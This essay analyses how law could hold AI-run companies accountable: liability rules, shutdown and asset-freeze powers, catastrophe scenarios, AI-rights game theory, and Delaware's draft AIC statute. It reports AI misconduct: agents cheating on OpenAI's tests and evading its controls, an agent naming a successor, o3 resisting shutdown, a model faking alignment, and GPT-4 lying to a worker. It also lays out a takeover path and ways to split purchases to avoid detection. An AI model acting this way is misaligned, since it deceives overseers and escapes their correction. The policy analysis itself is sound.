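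If she had unlimited liability and owned a house worth $400,000, her expected loss in the invented case would rise from $15,000 to $100,000. She would want to know what her agent was buying, and she would probably insure herself. The Future of Life Institute supports the general aim. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration includes the principle, quoted in the forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, that AI must not act as a "liability shield" for the people who deploy it.

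Fewer people would invest in AI-run companies on these terms, even safe ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that the scale of the risk will discourage the use of agents if deployers cannot manage and insure their exposure. Investors with small holdings would be especially reluctant, since one of them could have to pay all the damages. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders instead pay for injuries in proportion to their shares, so somebody who owned 1% of a company would pay 1% of the damages that the company could not cover. California had a similar rule for company debts until 1931, and it did not prevent large companies from operating there.

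Arbel and colleagues favor a milder rule, under which owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This is fairer to a careful owner whose agent does something bizarre. But it rewards owners for knowing as little as possible, unless courts treat failure to supervise the agent as carelessness in itself.

Owners can be judgment-proof too. A paid nominee with $5,000 adds almost nothing to what victims can collect. The rule works best on wealthy people who own companies openly, who already have the most to lose from prosecution or a bad reputation. It cannot affect a company with no owner, whose victims can collect only from money set aside in advance or from someone who helped it operate.

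### More liability for developers of opaque agents

The developer of an AI model is usually easy to identify and has far more money than the company using the model. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal covers only developers of opaque agents. Schneier goes further, arguing that the company that built a model should be responsible for any output that no person chose.

American courts are beginning to consider how far developers are liable. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for months. In court, the company argued that product-liability law did not apply because it provided a service. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground in May 2025, Schneier reports. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, and that case should test what safeguards a developer must have.

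Unlike the other remedies, this one does not make the AI-run company itself pay. If the developer has to cover the $400,000, a company with $60,000 still expects to lose at most $15,000 and still gains by breaking the rule, but the developer now has a reason to stop it. A customer whose agent runs continuously might pay the developer about $720 a month, or $8,640 a year, and no developer would accept an expected loss of $100,000 for that. The developer would ask customers for proof of insurance, watch for agents that break the law, and close the accounts of those that do. It might also notice that one customer runs a thousand companies, which a regulator looking at each company separately could miss.

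These checks would raise prices for everyone who uses AI agents, and developers would have to monitor their customers closely, which many honest businesses would dislike. If opaque reasoning makes models cheaper or more capable, society would also lose some of that benefit. An owner who knows that the developer will pay has less reason to be careful. Courts could reduce that problem by letting the developer recover its costs from the owner, but only if the owner has money.

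Limiting the rule to opaque agents makes it narrower but harder to apply. A court would have to decide how much of an agent's reasoning must be readable, whether false reasoning in plain English counts as readable, and whether the opacity must have contributed to the harm. The kitchen fire, for example, started because an agent bought bad chargers, and an agent whose reasoning was fully recorded could have bought them just as easily.

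The biggest gap is models that anyone can download. Their developers do not know who runs them, receive no payment from users and cannot close a user's account. Making these developers liable for every use might stop some of them from publishing new models, but an owner who expects to break the law could still run a copy of an existing one.

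## Suspending, dissolving and shutting down

When fines and damages do not deter a company, regulators may need to stop the business. There are at least five powers for doing this, and each stops something different. Calls for a "kill switch" usually treat them as one.

| Power | Who holds it | Speed | Legal process | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the running agent | Owner, model provider, server company | Seconds to minutes | None for the owner, terms of service or a court order for the others | Other copies, the web shop, signed contracts |
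| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a bank or sales platform | Minutes to hours | Usually just the issuer's terms of service | The agent, with any credentials that still work |
| Suspend or dissolve the company | The state that chartered it | Weeks to years | Notice, and often a court case | The software and all sister companies |
| Freeze its money | Courts and some regulators, acting through banks | Hours to days | Usually a court order, sometimes without warning | The agent, until its bills fall due |
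| End its computing or hosting | Model provider, server company | Minutes to days | Terms of service or a court order | The company, its money and any backups |

Suppose a regulator wants to stop Larkfield from selling the chargers that caused the kitchen fire. Larkfield has ten subsidiaries, each with $1,000 and its own copy of the agent. Larkfield still has the other $10,000 of Dana's money, $4,000 of it in Bitcoin. All eleven agents rent the same model. Seven run on one company's servers and four on another's. Dana is abroad and doesn't answer her phone.

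### Stopping one agent

The regulator starts with the sixth subsidiary, which sold the charger, and persuades the server company to stop the subsidiary's agent. The agent stops within seconds, but its page on a sales platform keeps taking orders and card payments. An hour later, Larkfield's agent finds that its copy has stopped reporting and starts another copy from the stored records.

The same would happen with most AI-run companies. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp as a vehicle for "arbitrary collections" of models, running copies and sub-agents, and no single member is the business. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent had designated a successor.

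The regulator then asks the bank and the sales platform to cancel the sixth subsidiary's passwords. This works better, because an agent that cannot pay or sell can do little harm even while it runs. An A-corp's revocable certificates would make cutting off the agent easier still, since every trading partner could see that the company had lost its authority. But the supplier still delivers the chargers the agent ordered last week, and Larkfield's agent can list them for sale under the seventh subsidiary's name.

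### Dissolving one company

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats the state's power to dissolve a company as a ready-made off-switch. But the paper also distinguishes an off-switch, which suspends an AI system and stores it so that it can run again, from a kill switch, which deletes it. Dissolution is closer to a kill switch for the company, but it neither suspends nor deletes the software, because a dissolution order applies only to the legal entity.

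Dissolution can also be slow. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC that has abused its powers, but the company can contest the case. New York's attorney general sued in August 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, accusing its leaders of misusing its money. In March 2022 a judge dismissed the claims for dissolution, finding that the alleged wrongs did not justify ending the organization. If a regulator took six months to dissolve the sixth subsidiary, and Larkfield's agent opened one company a week, the agent would have opened 26 more by then.

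When a dissolution order arrives, the AI agent running a subsidiary can transfer the subsidiary's stock and customer list to a sister company. Human managers who keep trading for a dissolved company can become personally liable for its debts, but an AI agent has no personal assets to lose. Dissolution is an even weaker deterrent for the "suicidal corporation" in *Human Indignity*, because its creator intended from the start that it would disappear.

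Only the government that chartered a company can dissolve it. An American state can withdraw a foreign company's permission to do business there, but the company continues to exist. To dissolve the Marshall Islands companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, an American regulator would need the Marshall Islands' help.

Suspending a company can be quicker than dissolving it. California suspends companies that don't pay their taxes, and a suspended company cannot sue, defend itself in court or enforce its contracts. The draft Delaware bill also includes suspension powers. Suspension hurts a company that depends on long contracts, but it may have little effect on one that sells $15 chargers, because buyers are unlikely to check whether the seller is in good standing.

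### Freezing the money

A freeze has to come without warning, because an agent can empty an account in seconds. English courts can order one without notifying the defendant, and the order can cover assets worldwide. American federal courts have less power to do this. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that they generally cannot freeze a defendant's money just because someone suing for damages fears there will be nothing left to collect. The family with the burned kitchen would have to rely on state law, which allows early freezes in some circumstances. Regulators can get a freeze more easily, especially in fraud cases. A federal judge can grant a temporary order without notice, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

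If the judge freezes only the sixth subsidiary's account, the order will cover at most $1,000. An order against all eleven companies could cover $16,000, but the regulator would first have to show that the other ten are involved. The bank still couldn't freeze the Bitcoin. At about $720 a month for each agent, the $4,000 in Bitcoin could keep all eleven running for roughly two weeks, or one of them for more than five months.

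### Ending the computing

Private companies can act much faster than courts. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. A judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler returned with a different host about five weeks after going offline.

Larkfield could recover faster. If the first server company closes its seven accounts, the agents on the other company's servers can restart the missing seven from backups. The model provider can stop all eleven agents at once, but only if it knows that the eleven accounts belong together. Even then, somebody could later load the stored records into another company's model or a free one, and the companies and their money would still be there.

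### All five at once

The regulator was wrong to use the powers one at a time. Stopping the sixth subsidiary's agent warned Larkfield's agent, which then had time to move the business.

A better plan would begin with a confidential investigation of the whole group, then use one court order to freeze all eleven companies' accounts. Within the same hour, the model provider, both server companies and the sales platform would end their services. The agents could not move money without computing, and they would have trouble renting more while the accounts were frozen. The court could then appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the companies, pays what they owe and closes them. Dissolution would come last, once the companies had nothing left to transfer.

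Police already use similar tactics against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly seized the servers behind the Emotet botnet. Emotet was back by November because some of the people behind it were still free. Larkfield could return the same way if Dana kept a backup and wanted to start again, so a shutdown needs a court order that covers the owner as well as the software. If there is no owner, nobody may be left to restart the business, unless an agent has already paid for a copy somewhere else.

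### Banks as a point of control

Coordinated action depends on knowing who is behind each account. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, an American bank that opens an account for a company has to record anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who manages it. A company with no human manager could not truthfully name one, but it could still complete the bank's form by naming a nominee, because banks may generally rely on what a customer tells them unless they have reason to doubt it.

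Banks had hoped to use the government's ownership database for these checks, but the Treasury ended reporting by American companies (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). American regulators have also proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and supervisors on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This is sensible for most purposes, but a bank would probably see little risk in a charger company with $1,000, because the risk from Larkfield is visible only to somebody who looks at all eleven accounts.

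Hoel and Aguirre's plan to cut M-corps off from banks, reported by Markovic, relies on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF sets standards, evaluates whether countries follow them and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot give banks orders, but its lists make banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with the listed countries.

The existing standards already do part of what Hoel and Aguirre want. Banks should look for a human who owns the company, then for one who controls it by other means. If they find neither, they should identify a senior manager. If a bank cannot complete its checks, it should refuse the account. The weak point is the senior manager, who may be a paid nominee. An update could require proof that this person can stop the company's payments without the agent's cooperation. It could also require banks to look for customers that share a controller,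 an address or a source of funds.

Banks sometimes rely on checks made by another firm. Kurz notes that FATF allows this but leaves the bank responsible for the result. That rule would be useful against copied companies. Without it, one careless check on Dana could lead to eleven accounts at different banks, with no one responsible for the mistake.

Any new standard would also work only if governments followed it. After a visit in March, FATF (2026) published an evaluation of the United States. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector leave the American financial system vulnerable. American officials had ended ownership reporting for domestic companies anyway, so pressure from FATF may not be enough.

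### How far cryptocurrency weakens these controls

Bitcoin has no issuer that could block a payment. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that usually track the dollar, do have issuers, and the largest can freeze the coins at a particular address. They have done so many times at the request of the police.

A wallet's secret key is also a weakness for an AI agent, because the agent has to store the key where it can use it. If the key is on a rented server, anyone who seizes the server may be able to copy it and take the money. In 2021, American investigators obtained the key to a wallet holding part of the ransom from the Colonial Pipeline attack and recovered about $2.3 million, a month after the company paid.

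Larkfield's customers pay by card, so a freeze would leave it with only the Bitcoin it already has. The same freeze would hardly affect a firm whose customers pay in cryptocurrency.

Software can be very hard to stop if it runs entirely on a blockchain. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its core programs kept working because nobody could alter or remove them, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning them. AI models are far too large to run this way. They need powerful hardware that somebody owns, so if a firm avoids banks, cutting off its computing is a more dependable way to control it than blocking its payments.

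### Customer checks by cloud companies

Server companies often know much less about their customers than banks do, and many accept anyone with a working credit card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, partly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. The proposal would not have covered an American owner like Dana.

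Other proposals would check only customers who buy enough computing to train a leading AI model. That threshold suits the risk of a dangerous new model, but it would miss a group of small AI-run companies. Eleven agents at $720 each cost $7,920 a month, less than many ordinary websites. A useful rule for AI-run companies would have to depend on what the customer does, for example by covering anyone who runs agents that can spend money.

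Checks of this kind would take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some server providers abroad would ignore them. The checks would be hardest to enforce on providers that accept cryptocurrency and don't ask customers who they are. A country could forbid its own cloud and internet companies to do business with those providers, though that would also cut off the providers' lawful customers.

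### Models that resist shutdown

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* cites research finding that resistance to shutdown, as in o3's case, can depend on conditions such as whether the model has finished its task. Results vary a good deal with the model and the wording of its instructions. Because the tests were staged, they show that resistance is possible but not how often a working business agent would attempt it.

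An agent's resistance to shutdown matters most when it controls its own server. An agent that rents its model cannot stop the provider from closing the account, but it could prepare by storing backups or paying for servers in advance. An ordinary instruction to keep the business running through outages might lead it to do both.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests that AIs would be more willing to accept shutdown if the law guaranteed that it was temporary, preserved the system and led to a review. It uses the off-switch game, a mathematical model in which a system's willingness to be shut down depends on what it expects to lose. The guarantee might reassure an AI that values its own survival. It would matter much less to an agent whose goal is to make money by December, because it would lose a month of sales during a month's suspension even if all its files were preserved.

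### The case for limits

Any power that can stop Larkfield in an hour can stop an honest company just as quickly. In February 2011, American authorities seized the domain mooo.com during an investigation into child abuse images and took about 84,000 unrelated websites offline for a few days. Visitors to those sites saw a notice about child pornography. An order to close a shared server or payment account could do similar damage.

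Automatic monitoring would make mistakes more common. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* describes a hypothetical trusted AI that watches other AIs and temporarily disables dangerous ones. Suppose a similar monitor watched 100,000 AI-run companies, 100 of which were breaking the law. If it caught 90% of the offenders and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would stop 90 guilty companies and 999 innocent ones.

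Shutdowns also hurt people who deal with the company. If 40 customers have paid the third subsidiary for chargers that have not arrived, a freeze leaves them without chargers or refunds, and the supplier may go unpaid too. Stopping the agents could make the danger worse, since they have the records of who bought the unsafe chargers and could send warnings. A court could let the receiver use those records to warn buyers, and use frozen money for refunds.

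American law requires the government to follow fair procedures, known as due process, before it takes somebody's property, including a company's. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* lists the usual elements, including notice, a hearing before an impartial judge, access to the evidence, a reasoned decision and an appeal. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much of this a case needs by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest.

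In 1991 the Supreme Court used a version of this test to strike down a Connecticut law that let someone suing for damages get a lien on the defendant's house without a prior hearing. But the Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In 1908 it held that Chicago could seize and destroy poultry it considered spoiled from a cold-storage company without a prior hearing, because the company could sue afterward if the meat had been sound.

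The poultry case is a good guide to Larkfield. A subsidiary that makes $300 a month loses about $70 if it stops for a week. A fire costs $60,000, so the pause is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-860 chance of preventing one. Dissolution would cost the company all its future profits, and once sales had stopped, waiting a few days for a hearing would do little harm. Officials should therefore be able to pause a company quickly on limited evidence, but should need much stronger evidence to dissolve it.

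*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* reaches a similar conclusion for future AIs that the law might recognize as persons in their own right. It would allow quick suspension, followed by a review in which a representative speaks for the suspended AI. The government would have to justify any extension at regular intervals. AI-run companies have a weaker claim to protection, but suspension is useful for them too because it preserves the agent's memory and logs, which prosecutors may need and deletion would destroy.

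Constitutional due process generally binds governments, not private companies. If Amazon or a model provider closes an account by mistake, the owner can usually rely only on the contract, which the provider probably wrote. Laws that punish providers for serving bad customers would make mistaken closures more common, because closing a doubtful account is cheaper than investigating it. A 2019 EU regulation generally required online marketplaces to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before closing its account. A month would be far too long to wait if a company were selling dangerous chargers, so a rule for AI-run companies would have to let providers suspend an account at once but require them to give reasons and a chance to appeal within days.

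## How many small companies could cause large-scale harm

Larkfield's chargers are an ordinary enforcement problem. The fires do serious harm, but a regulator that acts late can still stop the sales, and a court may still make someone pay compensation. A risk is catastrophic when late action no longer helps, because a great many people have died or humans have lost the power to change course. AI-run companies might contribute to a catastrophe by gaining political power, pushing people out of the economy, acting together, or giving a dangerous AI money and services. In each case, it matters whether a thousand small companies could do something that one large company could not.

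### Political power

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allows American companies to spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Much of the money goes through super PACs, which can raise unlimited amounts, and through "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave such groups more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms.

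Hoel points out that an AI running a company could spend money this way too. He and Aguirre fear a "rights monster", in which AIs use their first rights to win more until humans are disempowered. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI controls a company and its money.
2. It spends the money on elections, lobbying and lawsuits.
3. Lawmakers or judges respond by giving AIs more rights.
4. AIs use the new rights to gain still more.
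5. Humans can no longer overrule them.

Hoel's extreme case is the vote. AIs that could vote would soon outnumber human voters, because they can copy themselves.

Forming more companies does not help much with election spending, because the law does not limit how much each company can give to a super PAC. A thousand companies that each give $1,000 have the same effect as one that gives $1 million. Small companies also have little to give. If each makes $300 a month and donates all of it, 50,000 companies would need a year to match the AI industry's $180 million.

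The number of companies matters more when officials count participants. In 2018, Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes through different LLCs. When the Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on a proposed rule in 2017, it received about 18 million fake ones, including 7.7 million from one college student. Fake comments cost much less than companies, but an official would find it harder to dismiss letters from 5,000 registered businesses.

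Many small companies could also put pressure on a government that depends on their charter fees. At $500 a year each, 100,000 companies would pay the Marshall Islands $50 million a year, or about $1,250 for every resident. They could threaten to leave if the government tightened its rules. This would be a modest version of what Harari, in a passage O'Connell quotes, calls an "AI state", a country that non-human corporations in effect rule.

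Step 3 is the least plausible. AI-run companies would have to persuade lawmakers to extend AI rights that most voters don't want, while unions and other businesses spent money to oppose them. They could more easily win weaker safety rules or lower capital requirements, which many human-run businesses also want. These changes would make the enforcement problem worse without disempowering anyone.

Lawmakers could also stop the process at step 2. Federal law already bans foreign companies from spending on American elections, which covers the M-corps in the Marshall Islands scenario but not an AI-run company formed in Delaware. The Center for American Progress' *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant* argues that states decide what powers corporations have and could withhold the power to spend on politics. A state could try this for AI-run companies alone, though a court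 might find that it conflicts with *Citizens United*. A human owner could also still take the profits and donate them personally.

Some critics think this already describes existing companies. O'Connell says corporations behave as non-human intelligences that seek profit regardless of the damage to human life. Pluralistic (2026) describes corporate personhood as a way for the ruling class to create new "people" that serve it like a botnet. If they are right, banning AI-run companies would leave most of the problem in place. But human executives breathe the same air as everyone else and have children, and they sometimes refuse to do profitable things.

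### An economy that needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI breaking the law or planning a takeover. The paper argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, companies and governments have less reason to give people what they want. Losses in one area also spread to others, since companies that need no workers can lobby governments that no longer depend on taxes on wages.

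Andrew Critch described a similar process in a 2021 blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies automate their management because automated firms negotiate and deliver faster. These firms increasingly trade with each other, forming what he calls a "production web". Eventually people realize that the web's goals are incompatible with their survival, but by then they depend on it for basic needs and cannot shut it down. It keeps using up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

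AI-run firms could displace other firms slowly enough for people to ignore it. Suppose AI-run firms have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to other firms' sales rises by 3% a month. They would have half the market after about 13 years. In any one year, a voter might notice only that some prices had fallen and another employer had closed.

However, people could lose their jobs without losing control. If humans own the firms, the profits go to humans, and a government can tax those profits and share them out. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that owners and voters would let their power slip away while they could still prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who live on dividends or public payments rely on a government that no longer needs their work. Oil states offer some support, because governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less democratic.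 But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

A few giant firms, including ones with owners, could cause this process even if each registered a responsible human, bought insurance and paid every fine. The remedies in earlier sections would therefore do little to prevent it. Taxes and wider share ownership would do more. Ownerless firms would still make the problem worse, because no human would receive their profits.

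### Copies that act together

The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the Hugging Face attack were helping each other cheat on OpenAI's tests, and METR found that they had a general method within hours. Agents can evidently organize themselves without being asked. But most of the activity came from a single model, and the agents were taking the same kind of test, so one agent's success did not hurt the others. Two companies selling chargers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. In Andon Labs' simulated markets, agents from competing businesses agreed on prices and then repeatedly broke the agreements. METR's evidence therefore applies best to a group like Larkfield's, whose copies all work for one owner. It is much weaker evidence that a thousand companies with different owners would conspire.

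Those companies might still do the same thing at the same time without communicating. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another, and then mostly recovered. Pricing software can also weaken competition. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations that appeared to have started using it. In areas with just two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted the software.

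Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, imagines a more deliberate attack on a market. An AI-run organization with anonymous owners buys large stakes in a dozen firms in one morning and trades illegally on what it learns. By the time the authorities step in, investors have begun to doubt that the regulator can keep the market stable. But the organization would already need to be very rich to buy those stakes. A thousand small companies could split the purchases to hide the pattern for a while, but they would first need someone to fund them.

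Coordinated action could become a catastrophe only if the copies shared a goal or reacted in the same way, the damage spread quickly, and the copies kept going after people noticed. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because exchanges can halt trading and regulators can undo some of the damage from a price-fixing scheme. Coordination would be far more dangerous if companies running copies of one model controlled something people cannot go without for even a few days, such as electricity or hospital supplies.

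### A misaligned AI with a company

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that people do not want. Such an AI might use a company as follows:

1. It hides its real goals from its developer.
2. It gains control of a company, perhaps because an unsuspecting owner asks it to run one.
3. The company makes money.
4. The AI uses the company to rent computing, hire people and buy services.
5. It uses these to do something that humans cannot stop or reverse.

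AI systems have already done parts of this in tests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it passed its evaluations. In an OpenAI test, GPT-4 tried to hire a human online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

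A company would be most useful in step 4, because some suppliers sell only to businesses and staff are used to doing small pieces of work without knowing the whole plan. Many companies could split suspicious purchases more easily than one could, so that no supplier sees enough to raise an alarm. Suppliers of dangerous goods would have to compare their orders to notice the pattern.

Step 5 is the weakest step because money and staff are not enough to overpower a country, and an AI that could do so might not need a company at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen access instead of paying for it. A company is therefore most useful to an AI that is patient and not yet strong enough to take what it wants.

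### The case for giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs of roughly this strength but reach the opposite conclusion from Hoel and Aguirre. They argue for giving AIs property and contract rights, starting from the claim that AIs without these rights have every reason to fight.

They model humans and AIs as two players. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters in this game:

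| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and humans face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

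Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. Humans would still make the AI work for them but treat it less badly, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Both sides would accept this, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it. Since together they need more than 4,000, no split would satisfy both if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money.

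Contracts work better in the model because both sides gain from a trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets 0. An honest trade gives each side 3. If a court can make the buyer pay, cheating brings only 2, so both sides prefer to trade honestly. Courts can enforce a series of contracts to exchange computing time for vaccine designs, but they couldn't enforce a contract in which the two sides agree not to destroy each other, because no court would be left if one side broke it.

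Adding repeated trade changes the original game:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3 each per round |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein support the idea that trade encourages peace with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

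Once an AI has property to lose, the threat of punishment can also deter it. Salib and Goldstein do not think AIs need political rights, such as the vote.

### Would trade keep the peace?

In the model, peace is possible but not guaranteed. If an AI expects humans to attack, it can expect 1,000 from attacking and nothing from trading. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,001, the chance has to be below about 0.1%.

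The AI must also expect to stay in use for a long time. With one trade a day, 1,667 rounds take more than four and a half years. More rounds will not always make up for players valuing future gains less, although Salib and Goldstein say they generally will. If each round has a 0.1% chance of being the last, for example because the owner might switch to a newer model, the AI can expect to earn only 3,000 from trade, however long the game could run. Larger gains from each trade would solve this, but companies currently replace their AI models within months.

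Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AIs became better at everything, because an AI's time would be worth too much to waste. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could instead check ten contracts an hour, while a human can check one. Each contract the AI checks costs it $100 in lost research income, so it would pay a human $90 to do the job. But if it can run a copy of itself for $1 an hour, the copy can check each contract for ten cents, and a human could charge no more than that. The argument therefore depends on computing remaining scarce. Humans could also trade the computers, which they own for now.

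The theory fits ordinary AI-run companies badly, for the same reason that weakens the A-corp. If Dana can take all the profits, honest trade does nothing for her agent's own goals. The model best fits a company with no owner, where the AI keeps what it earns, and this is the kind that Hoel and Aguirre most want to prevent. The model also treats all AIs as one player. With thousands of separate companies, one AI could attack while the others traded, and a judgment-proof company would have little to lose by attacking.

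Other critics, like Hoel and Aguirre, object to the rights themselves. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane et al., 2024) warns that the idea of robot rights could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* predicts that AI personhood would also shield the industry from accountability and would entrench developers' political power.

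Supporters concede some of this. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* supports Salib and Goldstein's plan but accepts that it looks risky and would probably be unpopular. Another post, *Personhood for digital minds is good*, would allow AIs to own property and perhaps to lobby, though it admits that lobbyists often seek favors at other people's expense. It leaves open whether AIs should vote, because nobody yet knows how to stop copied minds from flooding an election.

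Rights might also make a dangerous AI harder to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* lists Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who have raised this concern, and proposes temporary suspension as an answer. This fits Salib and Goldstein's model fairly well, because an AI that trades daily would lose about 90 points if suspended for a month, and all its future trade if deleted. But humans would have to keep their promise to switch it back on even if the AI had frightened them, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that such promises are credible.

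### Small, poor and dependent companies

A skeptic could accept all these arguments and still doubt that AI-run companies will succeed on a large scale. Existing ones earn little or lose money. If a thousand of them each made $300 a month and pooled it all, they would have $3.6 million a year and need almost 28 years to save $100 million. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI spent more than that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

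Small AI-run companies also use other people's computers. Salib and Goldstein call current AI systems "low-power", meaning that humans can reliably control them, and note that an owner can turn one off at once. That now seems too optimistic, since the agents in the July attack evaded OpenAI's controls for days. But those agents depended on OpenAI's computers, just as a small company that rents its servers depends on its provider.

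The skeptic is probably right about most small AI-run companies. Forming more of them makes it easier to avoid fines, hide purchases and overwhelm regulators. These are enforcement problems, though hidden purchases could be far more serious. Most routes to catastrophe require great wealth, control of something essential or a very capable AI, and a company doesn't gain any of these just by copying itself.

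Average profits are a poor guide to the danger, because one very successful company could pay for thousands of others. Computing providers will cut off a dangerous company only if they can identify it and are willing to lose its business. If AI-run companies began to buy their own data centers, no provider could stop them by closing an account.

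## Laws that would charter AI-run companies

Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to give AI-run companies their own legal form. Their bills combine several remedies from earlier sections but divide the risk differently. Delaware's bill would admit companies one at a time to a supervised trial and shield owners from most of their companies' debts, while Argentina's would make one human liable without limit.

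### Origins of the Delaware draft

Delaware's plan began with a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to write legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News, the state's news service. The legislation was to create a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state relaxes some rules for selected businesses and watches the results. Officials were unsure what to test, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission they had "way more questions than any kind of answer". Government Technology reports that she thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules.

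The draft is dated June 2, 2026, five months after the deadline. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April, the investor Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project.

### Who may own an AIC

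The Delaware General Assembly draft would create a type of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The general rules allow the owner to be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the trial, however, only an "entity" formed in Delaware can apply, and the draft defines that word to exclude individuals. So Dana could not own an AIC directly during the trial, but Larkfield could if it were a Delaware company.

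The applicant must name a human contact for the regulators. The owner also has a human "member representative" who can act for it, and the AIC must give that person's details to its registered agent. Neither person has to own any part of the business. The application must disclose the criminal and civil record of the applicant's "key personnel", but the draft's list of required information does not mention the people who ultimately own the applicant. The committee that runs the sandbox could ask about them too. Otherwise, Delaware might approve an AIC without knowing which human profits from it, since the federal government no longer collects that information from American companies.

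The draft is stricter about missing owners. An owner that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must dissolve. Bayern's method, in which a founder withdraws from a company and leaves software in charge, would therefore fail, because the draft gives no grace period for the founder to extend. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's arrangement in which two companies own each other.

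But the same method could still work if one of the companies were an ordinary LLC. Suppose Larkfield is an LLC that owns an AIC. Larkfield admits the AIC as a member, and then Dana withdraws. Larkfield and the AIC then own each other, and no human owns either. The draft's transfer rules cover changes in who owns the AIC, but Larkfield has owned it throughout. Regulators could close the AIC if they judged the arrangement harmful, but they would first have to notice it.

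### Admission to the trial

An applicant would have to describe what it wants to test, how the public would benefit, and what could go wrong for customers and bystanders. It would also have to submit a plan for winding the business down, evidence that it and the AIC have enough money, and a list of the state laws it wants to avoid. It would have to swear that it has the technical ability to shut down its AI agent.

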